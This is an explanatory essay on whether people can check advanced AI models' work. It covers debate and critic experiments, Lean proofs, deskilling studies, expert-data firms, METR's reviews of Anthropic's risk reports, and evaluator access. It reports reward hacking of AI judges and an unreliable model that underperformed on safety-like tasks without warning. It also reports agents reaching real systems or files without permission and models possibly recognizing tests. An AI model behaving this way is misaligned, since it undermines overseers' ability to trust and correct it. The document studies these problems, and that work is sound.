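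Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. In an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who questioned an unreliable model did better on difficult questions than either they or the model did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed that data in *Confirmation bias* and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Some of the improvement may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

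In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and knew that it was usually right. They got 55% right before the conversation and 71% after it. The model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

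The model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all. People got 72 of these right. In 20 cases, the model had changed its answer during the conversation, and in 40, people had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the right answer together. Counting only those 40, people caught about 21% of the model's errors. Showing people arguments for both answers beforehand helped when the model was wrong but gave no clear advantage overall. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when they were wrong.

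Zhou and colleagues help the non-expert before the model does the work. Their system breaks a request for a website into small multiple-choice questions and turns the replies into a specification. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67.0% of the user's requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. But most of the users were simulated by models, and an AI judge scored most of the results. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did much better than real ones, so the gain may be smaller in practice. The method also only helps people say what they want, so it couldn't have helped Anna, who wanted to sell her condo, with a tax deadline she had never heard of.

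### Debate

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, a person or a model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be hard to defend against an opponent able to expose it.

Short debates failed to help human judges in the first experiments with questions about long texts. Debate did help in later experiments where only the debaters could read the text, but in 2024 the gains were smaller and less consistent when judges had the same material. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the hidden text an artificial barrier. A client who reads legal advice usually has the contract but lacks the knowledge to interpret it. Many of these studies also compared debate with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes debate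 look better because such an adviser is less reliable than an ordinary chatbot.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people without withholding any information from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. People chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

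The percentages come from about 92 people who read debates and 80 who had an adviser. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also argue that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain was not statistically significant. At best, debate moved laypeople from guessing to being right somewhat more often than not, which is not accurate enough for advice about a drug or a lawsuit.

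Models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop may be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for results like these. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the objections instead of testing them. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings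 are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is easy to test for before relying on a critic.

People have the same difficulty with claims they can't test. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI-written criticisms of research papers. One scientist approved several with the comment "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable."

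Debate also interests developers because they use AI judges to train models as well as to test them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution. The rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning what the judge would wrongly accept. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The best accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program compared the final answers with a key.

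In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle flaw. The answer key's success also shows why people use mechanical checks wherever they can.

### Proofs and software tests

Lean is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. A small part of it, called the kernel, verifies that every step of a proof follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a proof, no expert has to read it line by line, whether a professor or a model wrote it. Lean can also list the assumptions a proof relies on. Readers should check this list, because an author can add an unproved assumption or leave a marked gap.

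Lean certifies the formal statement, which may not match what the person meant. Suppose a bank wants proof that a payment program never lets an account go below zero. In Lean, the natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. If the programmer records balances as natural numbers, "the balance is never below zero" is true of every program, including one that pays out money the customer doesn't have. A valid proof of that statement wouldn't show whether the program prevents overdrafts. Somebody who understands both accounts and Lean must therefore read the statement and the definitions behind it. That is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it takes the same expertise.

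Software tests are easier to write but guarantee less, because they cover only the inputs the tester tries. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years, so testers choose a few and hope they are representative. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written patches found that they aren't always. Elasky and colleagues used a set of programming problems with new tests because the original tests had accepted too many wrong programs and rejected some correct ones. Similarly, an answer key in mathematics passes a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

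Software can check parts of some professional work, such as whether a cited court case exists, whether the columns of a spreadsheet add up, or whether Anna would meet the two-year rule on a given date. But a real case may not support the argument, and someone who knows tax law has to decide that the rule applies and write it into the program.

### When models know more than the experts

A judge that imitates experts is limited by their accuracy. A judge that perfectly reproduced the experts' first verdicts on GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations would have had an excellent validation score while repeating the errors in the experts' own solutions.

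Agreement with experts also means less when the experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts preferred the same report 58% of the time, and an AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The judge may be better than a typical expert, or the experts may have been close to guessing, but ten pairs of reports are too few to tell. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a warning that uncertain human labels can make a machine look as good as a person.

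Sandwiching also needs an expert to grade the result. Researchers can use it to test methods on tasks where experts still outperform models, but they have to assume that the methods will keep working on stronger models. The Remote Labor Index judge is a reason to doubt this assumption.

Critics don't depend on an expert in the same way, because a person can often check a specific objection that they couldn't have found themselves. If a critic had told Anna about her deadline, she could have looked up the rule and counted the months. Elasky and colleagues cite research in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but also became better critics, so critics may partly keep up. They also cite a comparison of four ways to supervise a stronger system, including debate. All four succeeded less often as the gap between the system and its supervisor grew. *Comprehension Audits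 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

Lean's check is the only one that works fully without experts to grade the work, because its kernel applies the same rules to every proof, including those no mathematician can follow. People have to understand only the statement being proved. Software tests work without experts to the extent that users can say what the program should do and the model can't tamper with the tests. But nobody has a formal statement of what it means for a takeover report to cover every serious risk, or for a diagnosis to be sensible given what the patient forgot to mention. For work like that, the most promising substitute is a critic whose objections a person can look up one at a time, but the people who judged debates in the best recent experiment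 were right less than 60% of the time.

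## Who depends on whom when few can judge?

People take most of what they believe about medicine, law or physics from someone else. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this can be entirely rational, even when the believer couldn't assess the other person's reasons. A patient may believe that a drug lowers his risk of a stroke without having read the trials or being able to judge them. But he has good reason to think that his doctor has good reasons, and Hardwig held that this is enough to make his belief rational. If the patient insisted on working everything out alone, he would end up with a cruder belief that fewer people had tested. Scientists also depend on each other in this way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment, so each had to rely on what the others reported.

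A layperson who doubts an expert can seldom dispute the evidence. But they can ask, as Hardwig pointed out, whether the expert is competent and honest, and whether the expert has a stake in the answer. Professions have ways of answering these questions. A surgeon has a record of past operations, and other surgeons see the work and can object to it. Patients can sue a careless surgeon, and a medical board can take away the surgeon's license.

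Models have only some of this. Millions of people ask a model questions, so it could build a far longer record than any surgeon, and a benchmark score is a kind of record too. But developers replace their models every few months, and experience with one is only a rough guide to the next. The newer model is usually better, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on tasks that looked like safety research, mostly without warning the user. A record also requires someone to note how the advice turned out, and nobody does that for most legal, tax and medical questions.

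Anyone can get a limited form of peer review by pasting one model's answer into another. This would have helped Anna, the condo owner with the tax question, because her deadline appeared in every answer from Claude Opus and in none from Astra. But large models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

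Liability mostly falls on the people who use the models. When two New York lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented, the judge fined them and their firm, not OpenAI. A client whose lawyer uses a model therefore still has someone with a reason to check the work, unlike a tenant who asks the model directly for legal advice.

### Does reliance wear down the ability to check?

Some users already find it hard to work without AI. METR couldn't complete its second experiment on programmers' productivity because so many of them refused to do part of their work without it. This reliance would matter less if they stayed as good at finding the model's mistakes as they were before. Skill clearly affects how often people catch mistakes, since very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment overruled wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

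The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy and concerns an image tool, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that had introduced software to point out possible growths on the video. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

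The study used real patients and an outcome that matters to them, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because it didn't randomize which doctors got used to the software, and other things changed at the same time. Including the 734 examinations done with the software, the centers' total rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed. With the software on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below their earlier unaided rate. Something other than lost skill, such as the workload or a different mix of patients, seems to have lowered detection both with and without the software. If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it while still doing nearly half of their examinations without help, so regular practice wasn't enough to prevent it.

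*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on learning that Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. They wrote small programs with a Python library they didn't know, and half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the correct code for them. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, and the gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished the programs about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

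Random assignment makes this much better evidence that the assistant caused the gap. But the sample was small and the quiz came right after the task, so nobody knows whether the difference would last a month, or whether people who use AI make up for it by trying more projects. The engineers were also learning a new skill, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost an old one. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it write the code, but they chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

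Neither study tested whether people become worse at catching a language model's errors. If they do, and their catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, twice as many errors get through, and the model would have to make half as many errors to make up for it. Models have improved at least that much on many tests, so a loss of skill needn't lead to more harm overall. The loss would matter most for the errors that better models still make, such as leaving out a deadline, because only a skilled reader notices those.

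A slower problem is training the next generation of skilled readers. Junior lawyers and doctors have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that models now do, and they would later have become the seniors who check the models.

### Hired experts

Developers have an immediate interest in the supply of people who can judge, because they buy the judgment they lack. They buy much of it through firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit professionals and sell their ratings, sample answers and scoring criteria. The developer then depends on whom the firm recruits and on the instructions those people receive.

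A leak in July 2025 showed how little a developer may know about those instructions. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet that Surge AI reportedly wrote for gig workers helping to train Claude and left in an open online folder. It listed more than 120 websites the workers could use, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the National Institutes of Health, and more than 50 they had to avoid, including those of Stanford University, *The Wall Street Journal* and the scientific publisher Wiley. Anthropic said it hadn't known about the list. Tom's Guide guesses that the reason for the bans was copyright, not quality. Nobody has shown that they made Claude's answers worse, but a contractor's legal caution may have influenced which sources Claude learned to rely on.

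Some of these firms also publish benchmarks. Surge AI made GDP.pdf and DAYJOB, and Scale AI made PRBench and helped develop the Remote Labor Index. Low scores on these tests can help the firms sell their expert data. The firms also know better than anyone what kind of data would raise the scores, although there is no evidence that either has sold a customer an advantage on its own tests.

The ownership of these firms can also create conflicts of interest. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which helps to rank models from Meta's competitors. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to take its work elsewhere. The rankings give little reason to suspect that Scale favors Meta, since OpenAI's models came top of PRBench at launch and Anthropic's Fable 5 led the Remote Labor Index in July.

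Developers have trouble judging experts' work, just as patients have trouble judging their doctors'. A machine-learning engineer can't tell whether an oncologist graded an answer carefully or asked a model for a verdict and passed it off as their own. The engineer can measure whether two oncologists agree, but they may agree because they made the same common mistake or used the same model. Experts also have a reason to hold back if they think they might lose their job to the system they are teaching.

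The developers know that their claims rest on this work. Anthropic wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. It advised developers to have measurement specialists and subject experts design tests together, compare AI judges with human experts, and report the statistical uncertainty. If a developer published enough detail about each test, outsiders could check whether it had followed most of this advice.

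### What the public learns from developers

Governments and the public learn most of what they know about the newest models from the companies that sell them, and sometimes they learn it late. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI model had accessed files on a government website without permission. Information Age later reported that the breach happened in June and that the government wasn't told for three months.

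Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed accounts a developer publishes of its own models. In them, the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, either through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or by speeding up dangerous research. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, and it lists among the limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

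METR reviewed three sections of these reports in 2026, with different levels of access.

| METR's review | What METR could see | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | The report and some non-public material | Very low | Inadequate to establish this |
| October: misalignment | The internal version of the report only | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
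| November: automated research | A private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Low | Models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's warning threshold |

In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey too small and coarse to show much about the risk. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field of research.

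In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to go on for the October review. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models improve, even if Anthropic keeps using the same methods. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would have concluded.

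Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company commented but kept their conclusions. They judged the evidence far from adequate, which is some sign that the veto power had not silenced them. However, the public would not normally learn of a veto, so it can't tell how many critical reviews never appeared.

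By November METR had much better access and reached a more specific conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold at which Anthropic's own policy calls for early warning. Anthropic sets this threshold, judges whether its models have reached it, and lists a change to it in the August report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the models have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The public has to trust METR about those findings, as METR previously had to trust Anthropic.

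Preparing material for outside reviewers can reveal problems before they read it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems over the internet, and reported three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agents doing the search had missed a set of records. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found the same four incidents and no others at least as serious. That is reassuring, but the company was relying on Claude to find Claude's misconduct, and no outsider could have repeated a search of that size.

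### Who lets the evaluators in?

According to Business Standard, the UK's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. But in autumn 2026 it lost access to some of the most important models for a few weeks, and it regained access through politics.

Anthropic had let the institute test earlier models before release, including Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time the institute had been left out of Anthropic's pre-release testing. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organization outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

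On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. The White House had reversed this decision by October 11. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the American request was also why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. ITPro had found no confirmed explanation at the time. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the outcome a big win for the UK.

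The institute had recently published an account of unsanctioned behavior by Mythos 5 during its tests. Nothing suggests that the institute lost access because of this, and the dispute seems to have been about which government should see the models first. But an evaluator that needs an invitation for every new model has a reason to hesitate to publish embarrassing findings, even if nobody has threatened it. The British government can at least lobby the White House, which a university group can't do.

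Evaluators who work inside the companies may have a more secure position. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees now had offices, computers and access at Anthropic similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators have less access and independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, can examine only specific questions and needs approval to publish.

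The companies only recently offered these terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although both companies' leaders had endorsed editorial independence in September. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't ask to approve whole reports. The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable, because someone who has worked inside one company could carry its methods to a rival. However, to judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need to know the details of how the company trained it.

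Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what the company expects of evaluators, including expertise, freedom to publish and no financial stake in the company. But a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there. The main protection is METR's ability to object in public, since Anthropic invited outsiders in with so much publicity that sending them away would be embarrassing.

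### The auditors due by December 31

The closest thing to a general obligation in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promises to control its models' behavior, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check the controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

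The accord had no dates until December 3. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

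The companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and they will write those standards themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies will meet regularly to agree on good practice. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write, so investors can compare audited profits across firms. Until AI auditors have similar rules, two clean audits may mean quite different things. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could confirm simple facts that nobody outside can check today, such as whether the monitoring a company describes was running.

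The audits will also leave out most of the harms that concern a patient or a taxpayer. The accord singles out hacking, biological and chemical threats, and METR's work at Anthropic is about catastrophic risk. METR's employees can't see customer data, so they can't count wrong answers about tax deadlines. For that kind of error, the public still depends on benchmarks, occasional trials, and whatever the companies choose to publish.

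### The case for depending anyway

Dependence isn't a defect in itself. People rely on pharmacists, elevator inspectors and calculators without being able to check them, and Hardwig's physicists relied on each other. A rule that nobody should use advice they can't assess would rule out nearly all professional help. If a model is more reliable than the available specialist, deferring to the specialist out of habit is a mistake. Some skills aren't worth keeping, either. Few people regret that accountants are slower than their predecessors at adding long columns of figures by hand.

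Developers' dependence on hired experts is ordinary too, since publishers and courts also pay for judgment they lack. Even the companies' control over their own evidence has a precedent, since drug makers run most of the trials of their own drugs. But drug regulators can demand the data and refuse to approve the drug, and no agency has that power over the models under the White House accord.

The argument is strongest for people who have no professional to ask. Some of the Los Angeles defendants who lost debt cases by default could have saved a good deal of money if a model had told them to check whether the creditor had sued too late. The clinical officers at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, who often have no senior colleague to consult, got mostly sound warnings from their AI tool.

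Whether such a person gains from using a model depends on what would happen without it, which the formula for expected harm leaves out. A model can be right more often than an unaided person and still do more harm if its mistakes lead people to act when they would otherwise have done nothing. In a made-up example, 100 tenants face eviction and have no lawyer. Without a model, 40 of them overlook a defense and lose $1,000 each, or $40,000 in total. With a model, only 20 make a mistake, but they follow the model's advice to stop paying rent and lose $5,000 each, or $100,000 in total.

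There is little evidence on which of these cases is typical, and it doesn't clearly favor the models. In Bean and colleagues' trial, members of the public who consulted a model did no better than those who used a web search or their own knowledge. No advice would have been the wrong comparison, because nearly everyone had some source of help. People might well do better with a newer model than with a web search today. Under Hardwig's argument, a person with chest pain and no doctor could then reasonably rely on the model if someone had shown that people in that position do better with it than without it.
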